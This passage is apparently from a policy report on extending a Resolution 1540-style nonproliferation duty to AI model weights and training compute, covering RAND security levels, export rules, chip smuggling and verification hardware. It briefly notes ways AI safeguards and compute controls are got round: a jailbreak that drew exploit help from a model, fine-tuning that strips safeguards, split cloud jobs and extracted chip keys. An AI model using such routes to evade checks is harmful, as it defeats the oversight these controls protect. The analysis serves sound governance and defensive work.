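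Between 2011 and 2016, the number of states that legally ban the private manufacture of nuclear weapons also rose from 115 to 146, and the number that ban the use of chemical weapons rose from 150 to 175. Recorded measures in Africa grew by ten percentage points while the Committee was working closely with the African Union. The Stimson Center adds that preparing a report makes ministries of trade, health and foreign affairs talk to each other, which may be useful even if nobody at the UN reads the report.

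The case for Resolution 1540 is strongest on reporting and legislation. The Committee cannot take all the credit for progress there, because the chemical weapons treaty and pressure over terrorist financing were pushing governments in the same direction. The evidence on enforcement is thin, and the Committee's figures contain very little about how states apply their controls in practice. Officials at a forum in Manila in March 2026 repeatedly said that an export control system could no longer be judged by its licensing procedures and control lists alone, and that practice mattered just as much.

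### Why few attacks prove little

Terrorists have not killed large numbers of people with a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon since 2004, but this is weak evidence that the resolution works, because such attacks were already rare before it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that without the resolution there would be one such attack every 25 years on average, at random intervals. The chance of seeing none in the 22 years to 2026 would then be e^(−22/25), or about 41 per cent. If the resolution had halved the risk, the chance would be about 64 per cent, only about one and a half times as high.

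Several other explanations fit the same record. Nuclear material is hard to obtain and hard to turn into a bomb, and states have their own reasons to guard their stocks. Police and intelligence agencies have broken up terrorist groups that might have tried to build one. Most groups that want to kill people find guns and explosives easier to use.

Smaller attacks did happen, including the Islamic State group's use of sulphur mustard, a blister agent, in Syria in 2015. The group then ruled territory where no government could enforce permits or inspect storage sites. Neither this attack nor the absence of attacks elsewhere shows whether the resolution was effective in countries with working governments.

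Seizure figures are also hard to interpret, because an increase may reflect more smuggling or better customs work. Similarly, a country that reports no thefts may have excellent security, or may not keep track of its materials. Direct tests would be more informative. A government could send a harmless but unlicensed parcel through its own customs, or hire people to try to get into a laboratory, and record how often these attempts succeeded. The resolution does not require such tests, and governments that run them have good reason to keep the results secret, since publishing the failures would show smugglers and thieves where security is weak.

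## Model weights as a controlled item

Resolution 1540 could rely on treaties and national control lists that already covered sarin, anthrax and plutonium. No international list exists for model weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Very few of them could plausibly help anyone build a weapon or attack a power grid. A state cannot sensibly guard them all, so drafters need a test to identify the dangerous ones.

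### Compute, capability or developer

The simplest test for whether to control a model is how much computation went into training it. California's law and the US export rule of January 2025 both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts, and an official can check it without running the model. But the figure doesn't measure capability, and some models achieve more with less computation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which it claimed could rival the leading American systems at a fraction of the cost. A specialised model trained on genetic sequences could also be worrying with much less computation, which is why the US executive order of 2023 set a separate threshold of 10²³ for such models.

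Testing what a model can do measures the danger more directly, but it is slow and the result depends on how the tester runs it. A model may fail a task when it answers from memory and succeed when it can search the web or run code. A government that wanted to keep a favored domestic company's model off the control list could choose a test that understates the model's abilities.

A rule can also apply based on who developed the model. California reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the June 2026 US order that cut off foreign users applied to two models from one company. Such rules are easy to apply, but they miss small firms with strong models and people who steal model weights.

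The most workable definition would probably combine two of these tests, using compute to decide which models must be examined and the results of the examination to decide which weights to control. That still requires evidence about what the models can help a malicious user do.

### What the models can help people do

The largest public laboratory trial found no clear benefit to beginners from using AI models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work through tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type widely used in gene therapy. Participants worked alone, were trained only in safety and using chatbots, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant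 ones. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Because so few people succeeded, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is wide, running from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore could not rule out that AI cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by about two and a half.

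The other measures slightly favoured the AI group. In the cell culture task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

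Models of that generation had beaten experts on written biology tests, but in the laboratory they often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A control list based on written tests would therefore have overstated how much these models helped beginners. Regulators also could not wait for a trial like this one for every model. It took eight weeks, and its results appeared six months later, when the companies were already selling newer models.

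Participants used the models with the companies' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous questions and answers, switched off. Their access was therefore closer to that of someone who holds the weights than to that of an ordinary customer, although they could not retrain the models. But Hong and colleagues tested only beginners. A trained biologist with bad intentions might gain more from the same model, or might not need it.

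The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had reported a larger effect on planning. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that beginners with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as beginners with only the internet. The two findings are compatible, since writing a plan does not require laboratory skills or equipment. Developers have acted on weaker evidence. Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025 each put stricter safeguards on a new model because they could not rule out that it would help a beginner make a biological weapon, though neither company claimed to have shown that it would.

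The evidence is stronger for hacking, because the model can do the work itself. The same British report found that models completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time, up from roughly one in ten in early 2024. In 2025 the Institute tested the first model that could finish tasks normally requiring ten years' experience. These capabilities are also useful to defenders, which complicates any decision based on them. Companies pay consultants to find security flaws in code and show how someone could abuse them. According to the law firm Steptoe, the June 2026 order against Anthropic rested on a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards, that got the model to do the same kind of work, flagging flaws in code and in one case showing how someone could abuse a flaw.

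This evidence supports guarding the most capable weights as a precaution, but it does not show that publishing them would lead to mass casualties. Any government that opposes a mandate will cite the trial.

### A theft that leaves nothing missing

Material accounting would not reveal the theft of weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. The copy can also be transferred quickly. A model with a trillion weights (or "parameters"), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A connection that carries one gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second would transfer the file in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At two bytes per weight, it would take 4.4 hours. Inspectors who visited once a month, as they might for highly enriched uranium, would arrive long after the transfer had ended.

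A developer can keep a register of every authorised copy and a log of everyone who opened one, and inspectors can check both. The developer can also calculate a "hash" of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight. Inspectors can use the hash to confirm that the file in a data centre is the registered one. But a hash cannot show whether another copy exists elsewhere, and it will not match a stolen copy that someone has altered even slightly.

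Model weights are large files, so a developer can make them slow to steal by capping outgoing traffic from the server that holds them. A reply of 1,000 tokens is only about four kilobytes of text, so a server that sends 10,000 replies an hour sends about 40 megabytes. If the developer caps traffic at twice that, a thief using all the spare capacity would need 25,000 hours, or nearly three years, to copy a terabyte of weights. An alarm on unusual traffic should go off well before then. But a cap protects only the connection it is on. Developers also have to move weights legitimately, for instance when they open a new data centre, so they need strict rules on who can authorise a transfer.

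A state cannot recover stolen weights as it could stolen plutonium. It could arrest the thief and seize a drive, but it could not prove that the drive held the only copy. A duty to guard weights would therefore have to require specific protections in advance, because it would be too late to act once a theft had exposed weak security.

### How secure is secure enough

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, offered a way to make "appropriate effective" security more precise. It set out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker a developer should be able to stop.

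| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, $1,000, several days |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, $10,000, several weeks |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, $1 million, several months |
| 4 | Leading state cyber agency, routine operation | A hundred people, $10 million, a year |
| 5 | Leading state cyber agency, top priority | A thousand people, $1 billion, years |

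Defining a security level by the attacker it must withstand lets the methods of protection change as technology does. Nuclear regulators similarly tell a power station what kind of assault its guards must be able to repel. Someone still has to judge whether a developer has reached a level, and a company that has never detected a theft may have poor detection. A break-in attempt by hired specialists would provide better evidence.

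A duty copied from Resolution 1540 would fit this scale awkwardly. The resolution is about non-State actors, which suggests level 3. But other governments' intelligence agencies are the organisations most able to steal frontier weights and use them on a large scale, and they probably want them most. Level 3 would leave the weights exposed to these agencies, and a state that stole a model for its own use would not be a non-State actor. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5 and that getting there would need help from national security agencies, so requiring level 5 would immediately put every state with a frontier laboratory in breach.

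Companies have also had to choose which attackers to defend against. In May 2025, Anthropic tightened its security with measures including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on outgoing traffic. It aimed to stop criminal groups and other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or attackers with the resources of a state. This was a reasonable place to start, but the company set the scope itself.

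### The American rule that nobody enforced

The United States came closest to controlling model weights the way governments control weapons materials. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any user in any country, including allies. The new control list entry, 4E091, covered closed models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. It excluded weights that a developer had published.

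The Bureau argued that every export of such a model increased the risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer was trustworthy and its government ran good export controls. It also accepted that American companies needed to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. The rule therefore required officials to consider how sensitive the destination was, how powerful the model was and what protection the recipient had agreed to before permitting an export. An international mandate could use the same approach, since it allows exports to places that can protect the weights.

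Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it, calling it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditor, the rule stayed legally in effect because the Department had only told its staff to ignore it and had not taken the steps needed to repeal it. Many accounts nevertheless describe the announcement as the end of the rule. GAO also found that the announcement itself counted as a rule, which the Department should have submitted to Congress.

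The Bureau formally removed entry 4E091 from the control list on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). For the eighteen months before that, the United States had a law on model weights that it had publicly promised not to apply, and a matrix like the 1540 Committee's could still have recorded an "X" for it.

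### Duties on companies in Europe and the American states

The laws now in force regulate how companies protect weights but allow companies to publish them. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that supply models with "systemic risk" to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its hardware. The European Commission gained the power to fine companies that fail to do so a year later.

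A code of practice from July 2025, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act, gives more detail. Signatories must set a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and outside non-state groups. They must protect the weights until they publish or securely delete them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This exemption is sensible, because guarding a model's weights is pointless when the public can get a better model for free. It also means that one company can end its competitors' duty to protect less capable models by publishing the weights of its own.

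California requires large developers to have a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer or modification. The state sets no standard for that security, but it can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. Companies must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but this duty covers the theft of a model's weights only once the theft has resulted in death or injury.

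New York's law will be similar, but with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Illinois will require audits from 2028. If the auditors examine security as well as paperwork, Illinois could be the first of the three states to learn whether the descriptions are accurate.

None of these laws could serve as an international standard without changes. California's is closest in approach to Resolution 1540, because it makes each company decide what is appropriate, just as the resolution leaves that decision to each state. Europe's code is more specific about attackers, but it is voluntary, and companies can show compliance with the AI Act in other ways.

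### Copies, fragments and services

A definition of controlled weights must also account for what people do to models after training. The table applies each kind of definition to four common cases.

| Case | Training compute | Tested capability | Named developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy | Covered if the original training counts | Covered once somebody tests it | Covered only if the rule includes altered copies |
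| Compressed copy | Covered if the original training counts | Covered unless compression weakens it too much | Covered only if the rule includes altered copies |
| Distilled model | Often missed | Covered once somebody tests it | Missed if another company trained it |
| Part of a file, or an encrypted file | Unclear | Nobody can test it without the rest or the key | Unclear |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further. The American rule counted this extra training together with the original, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) notes, so a fine-tuned copy of a controlled model would still have been controlled. Europe's guidelines handle this less well because they treat someone who modifies a model as responsible for the result only if the change is significant, while the changes that worry security officials are tiny. Gomes reports that the UK AI Security Institute found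 that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes, and that Qi and colleagues did it in 2024 with ten examples for less than $0.20. A mandate should therefore control any copy derived from listed weights, however small the change.

Compression is simpler. Developers often round each weight so that it takes up one byte or half a byte instead of two. At half a byte, the trillion-weight model shrinks to 500 gigabytes and usually loses some quality. The compressed file has a different hash, but it is still the product of the same training run.

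Distillation is the hardest of the four. Someone sends a strong model a very large number of questions, then trains a weaker model on the answers. The second model can gain much of the first one's ability with far less computation. It contains none of the original weights, so even perfect security for the weight file would not prevent distillation. Anthropic has repeatedly complained that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, do this to its models. A capability test would catch a dangerous distilled model, but only after someone had built it. Preventing distillation requires a separate duty to monitor how customers use the service.

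Under American rules, sending technology abroad generally does not count as an export if it is strongly encrypted from end to end and nobody hands over the key. The same approach would suit model weights, provided that the rule controls the key as strictly as the weights. Drafters would also do better to cover any substantial part of a model, because a rule limited to complete models would not apply to a file with one layer missing.

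Using a model through a service is outside all three definitions, because the customer never receives the weights. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the June 2026 order against Anthropic tested this limit by requiring an export licence. The order relied partly on the idea of a "deemed export", which treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as sending it to their country.

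Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that access to a model counts as an export, because a user sees the model's answers but never its weights or code, and the Bureau itself explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not release it. The essay accepts that giving a foreign employee direct access to the weights probably would count. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's authority plausible but its facts unclear. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, argues that a model's answer can itself fall under export controls if it contains, for example, the design of a missile part. That seems right, but it would justify controls only on certain answers, whereas the order covered every use of both models.

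The entry for weights was still on the control list in June 2025, although the Harvard Law Review essay also suggests that the government could not have relied on it because the Bureau had rescinded it that May. The entry would not have helped the government much, since it covered transfers of weights and Anthropic was not transferring any. Lawyers were still arguing over this even with decades of American export law to draw on. An international text would have no comparable body of law behind it, so it should cover weights and access in separate clauses.

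### The case for publishing

Supporters of open weights object to having a list at all. Their economic argument is strong. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, and Gomes cites a count of only 39 countries with public cloud data centres, 30 of which offer AI chips. With downloadable weights, a university in a country without such data centres can run a smaller model on ordinary servers, adapt it to a local language and keep its data at home. If the university has to rent a foreign company's service, another government can cut off its access, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June.

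Gomes also argues that restrictions push people towards unsupervised channels. The evidence for this is weaker and comes mostly from chip smuggling, including a network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and from a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using banned AI tools. This shows that people evade rules, but not that restrictions would leave them with more dangerous models than they would have if anyone could download the best ones. Gomes is right that fine-tuning can also strip the safeguards from closed models, but a developer that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect the training data and close the user's account.

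An essay in Just Security warns that shutting down American open models would leave Chinese ones as the world's default and might not slow China. More than 230 companies and organisations, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against broad restrictions after American officials talked of sanctions over Chinese open models, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. Several signatories have a commercial interest because they sell chips or cloud services to people who run open models, but the warning about Chinese models applies to any control that only one country adopts. It is a weaker objection to a duty on every state, if China accepted one.

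The best reply accepts most of this. An article in Tech Policy Press calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks, as other developers do. *Beyond the Binary* also looks for options between full release and full secrecy. A mandate based on this approach would require developers to test a model before publication and withhold the weights only if it crossed a defined threshold. Nearly all of the two million models on Hugging Face would be unaffected, and developers could still sell access to the few near the threshold. The mandate would hinder researchers who need the weights themselves, which matters because outsiders find many of a model's flaws by examining it directly.

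Some governments would also face a constitutional problem. In the United States, the First Amendment restricts laws that require permission to publish. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. A prudent mandate would leave room for such protections, such as a deadline for licensing decisions and a right of appeal to a court.

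### How long secrecy lasts

Keeping weights secret helps only until someone else publishes an equally capable model. In late 2024, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. By October 2025, it estimated the gap at about three months on average, using a broad index of capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute estimated four to eight months in its report that December.

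Suppose a developer tests a dangerous new model for two months before launching it, and an open model matches it three to eight months after the launch. Perfect security would keep that level of capability from the public for five to ten months. Under an exemption like the one in Europe's code, the weights would then come off the control list. Plutonium is never removed from a control list, but this list would hold only models from roughly the past year.

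Whether five to ten months is worth the effort depends on the danger. Software companies can fix many flaws in that time if they get the model first. Such staged access has proved practical. Steptoe reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026 to about 20 organisations approved by the White House, though OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default. Biological defences take longer, and a few months would not be enough to build vaccine factories or to make every company that sells synthetic DNA check its orders.

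The estimates may also be too high or too low. They are about a year old, and the gap has changed quickly before. They average over many tests, and an open model that matches a closed one at school mathematics may still be well behind at finding flaws in software. They also apply to a world where companies may publish whatever they like. If a mandate stopped companies from publishing models above the line, the wait would last until somebody outside the mandate trained a model of that strength, which takes a large number of chips.

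## Training compute as a controlled item

Anyone who wants to train a frontier model in secret needs thousands of chips, a building to house them and the electricity to run them. A government can find these more easily than a copied file of model weights.

### Where the likeness to plutonium ends

Material accounting works even better for chips than for plutonium. Both can be in only one place at a time, but inspectors can also check chips' serial numbers. If a register lists 2,048 chips at a site and inspectors find 2,000, then 48 are missing, and measurement error can't explain the gap.

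Few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to make them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that each item the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

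Large clusters are also hard to hide. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, as much as a sizeable town. But 16 need only about 11 kilowatts, little more than an electric shower. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

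The comparison with plutonium also fails because chips don't set off radiation detectors at a border. Chips have many lawful uses, such as running chatbots and forecasting the weather, so an inspector can count every chip in a building and still not know whether anyone used them to train a dangerous model. A customer can also rent chips on another continent, whereas a bomb-maker needs physical possession of the plutonium.

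### Four points of control

A government can intervene when someone sells chips, builds a data centre, rents out computing time or starts a training run.

| Point of control | Who holds the information | What a state could require |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sale | Designers, factories, distributors, customs | Licence, register of serial numbers, notice of resale |
| Data-centre siting | Builders, power companies, planning offices | Permit, declaration of chips on site, inspections |
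| Cloud rental | Cloud companies | Checks on customers and their owners, records of chip-hours |
| Training run | The developer, and partly its cloud company | Report before the run with an estimate of FLOP, approval for the largest runs |

Controls on sales involve the fewest companies, but a licence covers only the first buyer unless the state also tracks resales. A register could track each chip from manufacture to destruction.

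Power companies know which sites draw a lot of electricity, but they can't tell from that whether a site is training a model or simulating the climate. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

Cloud companies know more because they can observe signs of AI training such as power use and network traffic. In one set of tests that Ansari cites, software used such signs to identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but the tests did not include customers trying to disguise their work. A customer can also split a job, as money launderers split deposits to stay below a bank's reporting limit. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, which a customer could in theory split into 58 jobs of 10²² each. Cloud companies would have to share customer records to notice the split.

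Only the developer knows about a training run before it starts. Belfield suggests that governments begin by requiring advance notice, then ask for a risk assessment, and eventually approve the riskiest runs, as regulators already do for rocket launches. He would support this with anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres. An auditor could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that does not respond in time may be in use for an undeclared run.

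### Counting the operations

The usual estimate of the compute that a training run takes is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For every token, the program multiplies the input by each parameter, or weight, and adds up the results, which takes two operations per weight. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more.

DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion weights active for each token. The estimate is therefore 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which agrees with the rounded figure of 3 × 10²⁴ in Scher and colleagues. But V3 has 671 billion weights in total, and using that total in the formula would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eighteen times too much. A legal definition has to specify active weights, or two officials using the same formula could place the same model on opposite sides of the EU's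 threshold of 10²⁵.

Chip records offer a rough check on a developer's figures. DeepSeek reported using about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training run, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. On those figures, each chip averaged 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 35 per cent of its peak with 16-bit numbers, or 17 per cent with the faster 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Both are plausible. If DeepSeek had declared only a tenth of its tokens, the chips would seem to have run at less than 4 per cent of their 16-bit peak, and an inspector would have reason to ask what else the chips had been used for. The check would miss smaller under-reporting, because a badly organised run also wastes chip time.

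DeepSeek trained V3 with well under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and even further under California's 10²⁶. Yet V3 was the basis for R1, which challenged the leading American systems. A threshold of 10²⁵ covers companies that reach the frontier by using more chips, but it did not cover DeepSeek, which used fewer chips and used them efficiently.

### Sixteen chips for a week

The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues would require developers to report runs above 10²² FLOP, and would let people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. The commentary claims that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10²², assuming 8-bit numbers ("FP8") and 50 per cent utilisation, meaning that the chips average half their peak speed. An H100's peak with 8-bit numbers is about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so:

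16 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

The claim is correct, but it depends on the assumed number format and utilisation. With 16-bit numbers, the chips run at half the speed and need 14.6 days. If utilisation also falls to 40 per cent, they need a little over 18 days. The draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a developer cannot stay under the limit by switching to shorter numbers.

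At the same speed, 16 chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴, the level above which the draft bans training. The limit on unmonitored chips is based on this delay. Someone with a small hidden cluster could pass the reporting threshold within days but would take impractically long to reach the banned level. This works only if small clusters stay separate. Ten groups with 16 chips each could reach 10²⁴ in 73 days if they found an efficient way to train together.

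The new American rule on renting sets a far higher limit, equivalent to 758 H100s per data centre or group of linked data centres. At DeepSeek's reported efficiency, 750 chips could repeat the main V3 run in 148 days. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips for such a run from one foreign data centre without exceeding the limit, though other parts of the American rules might still stop it.

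### The American rules as they stand

The United States has tested compute controls more extensively than any other country. Its export rules rate chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is their speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number they process. An H100 scores about 15,800. The strictest category starts at 4,800, or lower for some chips that pack more performance into a small area, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025).

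Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that exporters already needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to supply a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another restricted country. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned recipients in those five countries are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Exports to the United Arab Emirates now need a licence too, unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight.

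Officials from the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule on renting, which is meant to prevent evasion. Operators have to add up the computing power at sites that work as a single pool, so they cannot avoid the limit by dividing a cluster between two buildings. The rule also covers customers who train models on behalf of a Chinese company. If a data centre will not provide information about its customers, the law presumes that the exporter knew of the prohibited use. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster. Systems used only to recommend products or content are exempt, subject to a reporting requirement. An international text could borrow most of these rules, but the presumption of knowledge would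 burden small data centres that have few staff to investigate who owns their customers.

Policy on direct sales to China has been less steady. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200. The conditions include independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China and Macau, according to the law firm Finnegan. By late 2026, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

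Congress may limit the government's freedom to change its chip export policy. Eastland reports that lawmakers have cleared three chip bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed in early December. As introduced, one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress 30 days' notice of certain licences for China and a chance to block them (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The Remote Access Security Act, a separate bill that the House has passed, would let the Commerce Department license remote access itself, which it now controls mostly by controlling the chips.

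It is unclear how well the controls have worked. They have made the best chips scarcer and more expensive in China, but companies have adapted. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the original 2022 rules by slowing the links between chips. The United States banned its sale to China only a year later, which gave DeepSeek time to buy the kind of chips it later used for V3. Strict controls also give China more reason to build its own chip industry, which would eventually weaken the controls. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which excessively strict regimes have this effect.

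### Smuggled chips

US authorities unsealed a federal case in December 2025 involving $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl. Introl describes the chips as seized, but Gomes reports that the network moved them, so the figure does not show how many reached China. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, $160 million would buy roughly 5,000 chips, more than twice as many as DeepSeek reported using for V3.

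Estimates of the total vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, put the number of AI chips smuggled to China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. Belfield, quoted by Ansari, wrote that most assessments found diversion "relatively small and insignificant". The two views may be closer than they seem, because even 140,000 chips would be a small share of Nvidia's yearly output but would fill nearly seventy clusters of the size DeepSeek used. Whether smuggling on this scale matters depends on how many of the chips end up in the same place, which the estimates do not show.

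### Checking where a chip is

Customs officers have little chance of finding a chip that a buyer in Malaysia has quietly resold. Location verification would let a seller or government check the chip's location after delivery. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light (about 300 kilometres per millisecond), the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

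If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel both ways in that time. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer, so a slow reply is a reason to investigate but does not prove smuggling. The method also depends on the key staying inside the chip, because a smuggler who extracted it could leave a small device in Singapore to answer in the chip's place.

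Setting up and running such a system with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, according to an analysis that Ansari cites. The H100 already has a secure area that could hold the key.

The Chip Security Act, another of the three bills before Congress, would require exported chips to have a way to reveal illegal diversion. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, lists the options as inspections, company statements and timed signals of this kind. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in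 writing, and Foster has an interest in the claim, but the method is simple enough to make it believable. The Association is right that the requirements are untested, at least in public, as there appear to be no published results from a large trial, let alone one in which somebody tried to cheat.

The bill could also require much less than timed signals. As quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the committee text would let the Commerce Department choose "periodic on-site audits" instead and give it up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal background, rightly objects that an owner who can predict a visit can move chips back for the day. The text also requires verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", which leaves about as much room for argument as "appropriate effective" does in Resolution 1540.

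### What the hardware can do

Location checks are one of 20 mechanisms that Ansari sorts by how close they are to being usable. These are some of the main ones:

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, on-site inspection, export controls, cutting off cloud customers, reports of large runs |
| Near term | Customer checks, chip registers, location checks by software |
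| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counters on chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches in chips |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large run only after several governments have approved it |

A government can use most of the mechanisms in the first row within its own borders, where it can demand records and punish lies. Rival governments checking each other would want the mechanisms in the third row, because these depend less on trusting the other side's records.

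An H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's built-in software could interfere with them. A counter used for a treaty would have to remain reliable even if the owner had a laboratory and a strong motive to tamper with it. Ansari argues that it needn't be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find later, like a broken seal at a nuclear plant. Even a powerful state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one at a time without leaving evidence. It would have a better chance if it tampered with the chips' design or manufacture, which a seal on the finished chip would not reveal.

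To prove how it trained a model, a developer would save copies of the weights at intervals, along with a record of the data used in between. An inspector could then rerun the training between a few of these copies and check that each rerun produced the next copy. The schemes researchers have described so far are not provably secure and are too inefficient for frontier runs. They would also expose valuable code and data to inspectors, unless both sides agreed on a neutral cluster for the reruns.

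Off-switches also raise a political problem. A chip could be built to need a new digital licence every few months, and to slow to 1 per cent of its normal speed without one. A country that imported such chips would give the licence issuer power over its hospitals, banks and laboratories. Requiring several governments to agree before withholding a licence would help, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

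Ansari cites an estimate that these mechanisms need 18 months to four years of development, then four more years to spread widely as new chips replace old ones. If work started in January 2027, they would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. According to the paper, chip-making is likely to stay concentrated enough for a few governments to impose them until sometime between 2032 and 2036. These dates are rough, but they leave little room for delay. Until the mechanisms are in wide use, an international agreement would have to rely mainly on inspectors, registers and company records.

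### How a threshold wears out
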